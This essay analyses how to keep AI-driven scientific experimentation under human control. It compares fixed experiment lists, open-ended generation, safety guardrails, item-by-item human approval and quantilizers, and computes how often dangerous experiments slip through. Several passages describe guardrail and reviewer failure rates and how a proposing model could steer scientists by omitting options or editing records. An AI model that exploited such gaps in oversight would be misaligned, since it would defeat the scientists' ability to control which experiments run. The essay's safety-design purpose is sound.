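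*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that generates hypotheses about baker's yeast and tests them with robots. A language model does only part of the generating. The researchers assembled about 60,000 facts about yeast from existing databases, and a program searched them for logical rules, such as a link between low arginine and poor resistance to lithium. After statistical analysis, the rules yielded 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The system ranked these, and the language model then designed experiments to test those it had selected and translated the experiments into instructions for the robots.

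The paper reports nine hypotheses about how a nutrient affects the yeast's resistance to a chemical or other stress. The effect was in the predicted direction for three, in the opposite direction for three, and unclear for three. After receiving the results of an earlier experiment, the system proposed one of the successful hypotheses, that a substance called aminoadipate would protect yeast from formic acid. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that each additional millimole per litre of aminoadipate improved growth by about 7%, and that the researchers consider this the first demonstration of the effect. For another hypothesis, the system found that the necessary measurements already existed, so the laboratory didn't have to repeat them.

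Only three of the nine predictions were correct, though the failures included real effects in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Brunnsåker and colleagues don't compare the system with a scientist who had the same databases and robots, so the result doesn't show that it found anything a person would have missed. People also set most of the limits. They chose the organism, the databases and the type of experiment, prepared the stock solutions, moved some plates between machines, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. The system is therefore closer to a very long list written by a program than to open-ended generation.

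In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), language-model agents do more of the work of drawing up and narrowing the list. Several agents each receive a short description of the apparatus and write research proposals without seeing one another's. Another agent acts as principal investigator and selects from each batch. A separate agent checks the resulting manuscript against the full specification of the apparatus. It doesn't see the earlier discussion, so it is less likely to adopt the investigator's reasoning. People still determine what the apparatus can do. Separating the agents may make the proposals more varied, but it can't supply knowledge that all of them lack.

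*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) also removed people from the choice of topic. An agent looked for ways to apply recent technologies to problems in other fields, screened its ideas for known kinds of failure, and got criticism from a different model. In all five runs, it went from its own question to a revised paper without research input from people. People had written its instructions for finding a question, and it could use only a laptop. The paper reports every run, which makes the result more credible than a selection of the best papers would be. However, the judges that rated the agent's papers at or near the standard of an academic workshop were AI models, and they saw only the text.

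There is evidence that such judges are unreliable. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. AI referees who saw only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When an agent turned 156 major criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, 77 overturned the main conclusion of the study they criticized.

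The 936-agent study also bears on whether models would fill the gaps in scientists' lists. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour but 0.39 points lower for novelty. In continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, 20% of their studies introduced something new, such as a method or problem, compared with 90% of published human papers. That comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because major conferences, which favour new methods, had accepted the human papers, whereas the agents' studies had not been through any such selection. The small novelty gap between the agents' papers and ordinary preprints is a fairer estimate, though it depends on the same kind of text-only judging.

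People had set the agents' topics, hardware and budgets, which may have limited their originality. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring, much as human scientists concentrate on well-known molecules and genes. A laboratory that wants variety should therefore keep its proposing agents apart, as the quantum-spin system does.

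Ideas that look good on paper may also fail when somebody tries them. Chenglei Si and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking 43 researchers to carry out ideas in language processing, some written by experts and some by a language model. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. After the researchers carried out the projects, ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts', which eliminated the model's lead. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* describes a smaller test, in which agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code tried to carry out four machine learning ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. Both tests used models that are now old, and four ideas are too few to establish a failure rate. Still, the results suggest that a laboratory shouldn't judge a generator by how impressive its proposals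 sound.

Open-ended generation is meant to find decisive experiments that competent scientists would have left off their lists, but none of this work directly measures whether it does. Researchers could test this by asking scientists to write their list first, having a model add to it, and running the best experiment from each source. The model's experiments would have to be better by enough to justify the extra checking.

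### Whether restricted systems lose to freer ones

Even if a fixed list is safer, laboratories may abandon it because their competitors do better without one. The essayist Gwern Branwen made a more general argument in 2016, that "tool AIs", which only give people information, would lose to agents for two reasons. First, a system is slower if people have to carry out or approve each step. Second, a system that can choose its own data and computations learns more than one that is given them, so it also becomes more intelligent. Critics of Scientist AI have applied this argument to science, saying that a laboratory that stops its model from exploring will always trail one that doesn't.

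How much people slow the work down depends on the kind of research. If a culture takes a month to grow, an hour spent reading the protocol makes almost no difference. If the experiments run on a computer, people can become the main cause of delay. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents worked for a few weeks on five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and the researchers estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. The agents also proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth area, but nobody has run them. A competitor that skips the review would produce more papers, but it wouldn't know how many were right.

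The argument about learning is weaker against a fixed-list design than against a model that only reads existing data, because a fixed-list system also chooses which data to collect and can base each choice on the results so far. Giving the model more freedom also doesn't always improve its choices. In 20 Questions, the language models did much worse when they picked the question themselves than when the formula picked it.

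A more theoretical objection is that a model can't learn what causes what unless it acts. Two quantities may rise together because one causes the other or because a third causes both, and observation alone often can't show which. One reply is that some assumptions help, such as that causes come before their effects and that people's causal claims are usually right. Critics answer that such a model would only index what people already know. But the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose includes experiments. If a scientist adds a chemical to half the cultures, chosen at random, the results reveal the chemical's effect no matter who decided to add it. The model needs data from interventions, but people can carry them out for it.

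Even if competition forced laboratories to adopt open-ended generation, it wouldn't follow that they also had to adopt agents. A laboratory can give up its list and still use a predictor and a generator whose training never rewards them for real-world effects. Bengio and colleagues propose this approach and argue that science "may not" need agentic AI. However, the generator might itself propose an agent. Critics have pointed out that if someone asks Scientist AI how to cure cancer, the best answer might be to build an AI agent that would find a cure. A scientist wouldn't include that in a list of twenty protocols by accident, but a generator with no limits on its subject matter could propose it.

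The competitive argument seems strongest for research that computers can do quickly and check with few resources, and weakest for slow laboratory work on a well-understood type of experiment. The argument is about what laboratories will do, not what is safe. If the argument is right, the quality of the guardrail matters even more, because laboratories will depend on it.

### Judging experiments that nobody has read

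A scientist has read every experiment on a handwritten list before the model scores it, but the guardrail may be the first check on a generated experiment, and it has to check every new one. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 experiments a week, 1% of them are dangerous, and the guardrail blocks 99% of the dangerous ones. On average, one dangerous experiment gets through every ten weeks, or about five a year. A guardrail with the same accuracy would let far fewer through if it only had to check twenty protocols once.

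The guardrail is also likely to be least accurate on unfamiliar experiments, because it has little relevant data. Bengio and colleagues' proposed design partly allows for this, since it averages over different theories and should report more risk when uncertainty is high. Suppose the guardrail blocks any experiment with an estimated chance of harm above 0.1%, and a familiar procedure has a chance of 0.01%. For an unfamiliar procedure, it assigns a 90% probability that the risk is the same and a 10% probability that a mechanism poorly covered by its data raises the risk to 1%. The average is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, so the guardrail blocks the experiment.

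This caution limits discovery. If the guardrail blocks most experiments whose risk it can't estimate confidently, the laboratory will mainly get experiments similar to those its scientists could have listed. Raising the threshold would let through more unusual experiments, both harmless and dangerous. The caution also works only if the guardrail's risk estimate reflects its uncertainty. If every theory it averages over wrongly implies that a procedure is safe, the estimated risk will be low, however unusual the procedure is.

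Bengio and colleagues also suggest that the guardrail reject queries whose premise has a probability below a small threshold, especially if harm could result. A conditional probability is undefined if the condition is impossible, and a computer may calculate it badly if the condition is extremely unlikely. This rule needs careful wording when the query describes an experiment. A routine protocol with thirty settings and ten possible values for each is one of 10^30 combinations, so a laboratory is very unlikely to run exactly that one. If the threshold applied to the whole protocol, the guardrail would reject almost everything. It would make more sense to apply the threshold only to what the query assumes about the world, such as that a certain strain is harmless, and to take the choice of protocol as given.

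In the Scientist AI plan, the generator and the guardrail may also make the same mistakes, because both rely on the same kind of model. If that model has not learned that two genes together make a bacterium more dangerous, the generator can propose combining them because the result would be informative, and the guardrail will not flag the danger. Maier notes that many of the 936 agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models. A guardrail built separately and trained on different data would help, although much of the scientific literature would probably be in both training sets.

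For the near future, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails, though they acknowledge that these are not perfectly reliable. Such a guardrail could check a proposed experiment against a written safety policy and explain any problems it finds. A laboratory could test it on known hazards described in unfamiliar terms, and on harmless procedures that sound alarming. But people have to write those tests, so the tests can't include a danger that nobody has recognised yet.

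## Designs that combine generated candidates with human approval

Some designs fall between a fixed list and open-ended generation. The model contributes some of the candidate experiments, and people keep a say over which ones run. These designs differ mainly in what the model may add and who can remove its additions.

### Open theories, bounded experiments

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses a language model (GPT-5.6-Luna in the main tests) only to suggest laws that might explain the data. Numerical code does the rest. People supply a description of the problem, a few first measurements and a space of permitted experiments. The system returns a weighted set of laws and, at each step, the next experiment to run.

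The code fits each law's constants to the data and gives the law a weight proportional to e^(−BIC/2). In the enzyme tests, BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) is

BIC = N ln(RSS/N) + C ln N,

where N is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and C is the number of constants. A lower value is better. With 15 measurements, a law with one extra constant has to reduce the squared error by about a sixth to make up for the added complexity. The code then looks for the experiment on which the laws disagree most, which it measures by the weighted variance of their predictions. If the best law fits badly, the language model receives the data and suggests more laws.

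Murphy sets different limits on the experiments in each of three simulations. For enzyme reactions, the code can choose any values within fixed ranges for seven settings. For the blood sugar of virtual diabetes patients, it picks from 48 templates, which combine three meal sizes, two mealtimes, four insulin doses and two delays. The largest dose is 1.5 units, so even a badly mistaken theory from the language model cannot lead to a larger one. For a simulated nerve cell, the code picks from 90 patterns of electric current. Yuh and colleagues limit their experiments similarly, with ranges for most tasks and a menu of 100 patients for one.

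Murphy compared the open pool of laws with a closed pool of nine standard laws on 57 simulated enzyme reactions, nine of which follow a law in the closed pool. Both versions started from the same three measurements and chose experiments by the same rule. After 15 measurements, the open version's pass rate on an accuracy test was 33.3 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 43.9). The whole gain came from the 48 reactions whose laws were outside the closed pool, where the difference was 39.6 points, since both versions passed every time on the other nine.

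Opening the pool therefore did no measurable harm on familiar reactions. On the easy tasks in the enzyme test by Kabra and colleagues, however, a system with a fixed library found the right form of the law more often than one that generated theories. The results probably differ because Murphy kept the nine standard laws and added to them, while the system that generated theories in the enzyme test had no library. A laboratory that opens its list of theories should probably keep the textbook ones on it. Murphy's comparison doesn't show when the language model's help matters most, because the open version got up to 12 extra laws at the start and more later.

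The closest comparison by Yuh and colleagues kept the pool open throughout and varied what the language model was told about the current laws. On both benchmarks, the final prediction error was highest when the model was given neither the laws' weights nor the pattern of their errors, and lowest when it was given both. An open pool seems to work better if the model is told where the current laws fail.

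People set limits even on an open pool. Yuh and colleagues allow each law at most six constants and 15 operations on most tasks, and only a short list of functions. In four of their 28 tasks, the true law can't be written in this vocabulary, in one case because it needs a sine and a cosine.

In both systems, only people can add or remove candidate experiments. The language model proposes laws, and the code drops those with too little support. But a new law can change which permitted experiment runs, and Murphy's measure of disagreement makes this easier. As Murphy notes, it has no upper limit, whereas the information an experiment gives about which law is true can't exceed the remaining uncertainty. Suppose two leading laws have weights of 49.5% each and a third has 1%. In one experiment, the leading laws both predict a rate of 10 and the third predicts 110. In another, the leading laws predict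 10 and 20, and the third predicts 15. The disagreement is 99 for the first experiment and about 25 for the second, so the code runs the first. But the first can yield at most 0.08 bits of information about which law is true, while the second yields about one bit if the measurements are accurate to within a unit. Yuh and colleagues estimate the information gain itself, which largely avoids the problem.

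The design can't add an experiment that is missing from the menu. Murphy's nerve-cell simulator includes drugs that block ion channels, one of which stops sodium-dependent spikes but not calcium-dependent ones. The main test left these drugs off the menu, so a language model that thought of using one couldn't request it. The design can also fail to find the law. About a fifth of Murphy's enzyme runs still failed the accuracy test with 25 measurements. In one example after 15 measurements, the system settled on a formula that levels off, although the true rate kept rising as a power of the concentration.

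### A list that includes "none of these"

A laboratory can keep both lists closed and add one more answer, "none of these". The model then either picks an entry or asks people to write something new. A list of 20 entries has 21 possible answers, so a pick carries at most 4.4 bits of information instead of 4.3. The model still cannot add candidates, and it can reject a whole list only by declining to pick from it.

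A request for new candidate experiments is much more useful if it specifies what kind is missing from the list. Low scores alone don't show whether the list is poor or the question is nearly settled. The remaining uncertainty and how well the best theory fits the data help distinguish these cases.

| Best theory fits? | Remaining uncertainty | Best score on the list | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
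| Yes | High | High | Run the top entry |
| Yes | High | Low | Write new experiments |
| Yes | Low | Low | Stop, or check the answer another way |
| No | Any | Any | Write new theories |

The fit is harder to compute. One method is to calculate how improbable the results would be under each theory. Suppose the bacteria laboratory runs experiment A, the pump-blocking chemical, 12 times and the bacteria die six times. The pump theory gives a 90% chance of death in each run, so the probability of six or fewer deaths is about 0.05%. The enzyme theory gives a 10% chance, so the probability of six or more deaths is also about 0.05%. If the threshold is 0.1%, both theories fail and the code returns "no theory fits". Experiment A would still score 0.53 bits, so the problem can't be detected from the information score. If the code repeats the check after every run, it has more chances to raise a false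 alarm, so the threshold should be stricter.

Another method is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose the scientists give it 5% at the start and assume that, if it is true, the bacteria die half the time. After three deaths in six runs its probability is 53%, and after six in 12 it is 96%. This works well here because a yes-or-no result leaves little to specify. For continuous measurements, somebody has to say what "something else" predicts, and if that prediction is spread over too wide a range, "something else" can end up less probable than even a bad theory. Similarly, Murphy points out that making the space of constants allowed by an ordinary law ten times larger, without improving the fit, reduces the support for the law about tenfold.

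Murphy's own system reserves no probability for laws outside the pool, so the weights of the current laws always add up to one. It relies on a third method, which calculates the median percentage error between the best law's predictions and the measurements. If that error is above a threshold, the language model suggests new laws. A laboratory could alert its scientists instead. In one run that Murphy illustrates, a poor fit led to new laws twice in 22 experiments, which would be a light load for a human team.

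Using the median keeps a single bad measurement from triggering the alarm, but it can also hide an important error. If five predictions miss by 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 60%, the median is 3%. Murphy acknowledges that this can delay the response to an informative failure. It would help to show the scientists the largest error as well. Errors can also look small because the estimated noise is large, and Yuh and colleagues warn their language model that this can happen even when the law has the wrong form.

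This kind of alarm can't detect a mismatch that the measurements don't reveal, such as a peak in growth between the only two temperatures measured. It also doesn't go off when the list is merely mediocre. Experiment A scores well enough that the laboratory would never learn that deleting the pump gene would have scored 0.92 bits. The extra answer therefore reduces the loss from omitted experiments only when the list is visibly bad.

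### Approval item by item

In a third design, the model proposes each experiment and scientists approve or reject it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026), a preprint, describes a biomedical version. The AI reviews hypotheses as results come in and records which hypothesis each result was meant to test, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. The preprint contrasts this with mathematics and program search, where methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have done well because checking a candidate by computer takes almost no time or money. Biomedical tests, by contrast, are slow and expensive, and each answers only part of a question.

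Human approval therefore adds little delay to slow laboratory work, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time when the experiments come in large batches. BioDiscoveryAgent's five rounds of 128 genes, for instance, would require 640 reviews. At five minutes each, that is 53 hours of reading, or nearly 11 hours per round. At half an hour each, it is 320 hours, or eight working weeks. If the scientists turn down one proposal in five, they have to review 800 proposals to approve 640.

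These figures are too pessimistic for a gene screen, where reviewers need to read the shared procedure only once. When protocols differ, reviewers have to read each one.

It is also uncertain how reliably experts catch bad proposals. In the work of Chenglei Si and colleagues, discussed earlier, reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but the lead disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas. Those reviewers were judging scientific promise, not danger, but the result suggests that even specialists can overrate a written proposal. AI reviewers aren't obviously better. In the 936-agent study, AI referees missed five of 16 flawed drafts and objected to most of the corrected ones.

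Small error rates add up over 640 reviews. If 1% of proposals are dangerous and a reviewer catches 90% of them, the chance of approving at least one dangerous experiment is 1 − 0.999^640, or about 47%. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce it to about 6% if the two reviewers' errors were independent, but two microbiologists with the same training may well miss the same hazard.

A laboratory can measure how often its reviewers catch faulty proposals by planting some with known faults among the real ones. It needs to plant many, because if reviewers catch nine out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%, while catching 90 out of 100 narrows the range to between 82% and 95%. Without such a test, the approval record is very little evidence of how well reviewers catch faults, since someone who approved everything without reading it would be right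 about 99% of the proposals.

In these designs, the scientists can reject any option, but the model proposes the options. It can therefore influence their choice by leaving some out, and in Zitnik's version also through the record they consult when they decide. Keeping the raw results where the model can't edit them would limit the second kind of influence.

Human approval of generated candidates may reduce the loss from omitted experiments, depending on the reviewers. Recognising a good experiment is easier than inventing one, and a scientist who never thought of deleting the pump gene would probably see the point at once. However, reviewers may reject unfamiliar proposals out of the same habits that kept them off the list, much as chemists neglected the less popular amines. Asking reviewers to write down a reason for each rejection would at least show whether this is happening.

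### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers* in 2016 as an alternative to systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, here the probability that human scientists would propose each protocol. It ranks the protocols by score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random from that fraction in proportion to its base probability.

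In a laboratory, a language model trained to imitate the staff's own protocols could write 1,000 drafts. The predictor would score them, and ordinary code would keep the 50 highest-scoring drafts (q = 0.05) and choose one of those at random.

The appeal of the method is a bound on harm that makes no assumption about the scores. Let B(x) be the base probability of protocol x and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Protocols outside the top fraction have Q(x) = 0, and those inside have Q(x) = B(x)/q, so in every case Q(x) ≤ B(x)/q. If the harm c(x) is never negative, then

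expected harm = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(x)c(x).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of running a random human-like protocol. With 1,000 drafts and 50 finalists, the same limit holds exactly, because each draft has at most a 1-in-50 chance of being chosen.

Suppose that one human-like protocol in 10,000 releases a toxic gas and does five million units of damage. A random draft then has an expected harm of 500 units. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 has an expected harm of at most 10,000 units, even if the predictor gives the gas-releasing protocols the highest scores. If the scores are unrelated to danger, the expected harm stays at 500. A system that searched all possible protocols for the highest score could choose one that releases the gas every time, doing the full five million units of damage.

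Taking the best of 20 independent drafts has the same worst case, a factor of 20, as a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 5%, but the quantilizer's choice is better on average. If the value of the drafts follows a bell curve and the scores are exact, the quantilizer's choice averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.87 for the best of 20. Tightening the quantilizer's cut-off from the top 10% to the top 1% raises this average only from 1.75 to 2.67 but makes the bound ten times weaker.

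The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe, which is hard to confirm. To be 95% sure that fewer than one draft in 10,000 is dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 drafts and find none that are dangerous. At five minutes per draft, that takes 2,500 hours. If the imitation is poor and one draft in 100 is dangerous, the bound on the chance of choosing a dangerous draft rises to 20%.

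A generated protocol that closely imitates a human-written one may also miss what made the original safe. A scientist might propose a risky reaction because she plans to stand beside it and stop it if it overheats. If a robot runs the same protocol, that safeguard may be missing.

Repetition also weakens the bound. In the gas example, the chance of choosing a dangerous protocol is at most 0.2% per round, but over 100 rounds it could reach nearly 20%. The bound weakens faster when the hazard comes from a sequence of experiments, because the factors multiply. If human scientists would run a certain hazardous sequence of three experiments once in a million programmes, quantilizing each round separately could make it 20³, or 8,000, times as likely, raising its probability to 0.8%. Over ten rounds the factor is about 10^13, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The laboratory could instead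 have the model draft complete ten-round programmes and quantilize those, which brings the factor back to 20, but the drafts would have to specify in advance how each round depends on earlier results.

The bound also applies to good ideas. If the imitated scientists would propose deleting the pump gene once in a million drafts, the quantilizer will choose that experiment at most 20 times in a million, however high it scores. A quantilizer finds better versions of what people already do, so it recovers little of the value lost when people leave good experiments off their lists.

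### The designs compared

One combination of these designs removes much of the reviewing. A model could propose 50 protocols, and scientists could approve 20 of them as a fixed list for the whole programme. The scientists would review only those 50 protocols, however many experiments follow, and could add their own to the list before the model starts scoring.

The table assumes lists of 20 protocols, 90 templates for the design with open theories, and q = 0.05 for the quantilizer.

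| Design | Selection strength per choice | Who introduces experiments | Who strikes them out | Review load | Omission cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | At most 4.3 bits | Scientists | Scientists | 20 protocols, once | Whatever the scientists missed |
| Open theories, bounded experiments | At most 6.5 bits | Scientists; the model adds only theories | Scientists | 90 templates, once, plus any new theories | Lower for theories, unchanged for experiments |
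| List with "none of these" | At most 4.4 bits | Scientists | Scientists | 20 protocols, plus new entries after each alarm | Lower only when the list is visibly poor |
| Item-by-item approval | No fixed limit on what the model proposes | Mainly the model | Scientists | Every proposal, such as 640 | Lower if reviewers accept unfamiliar ideas |
| Quantilizer | No protocol becomes more than 20 times as likely | A model imitating scientists | The score cut-off, and scientists if they review the choice | None per choice, but about 30,000 drafts to test the base | Nearly unchanged, since rare ideas stay rare |
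| Open-ended generation | No fixed limit | The model | The guardrail | None, unless people also read the proposals | Possibly the lowest, but untested |
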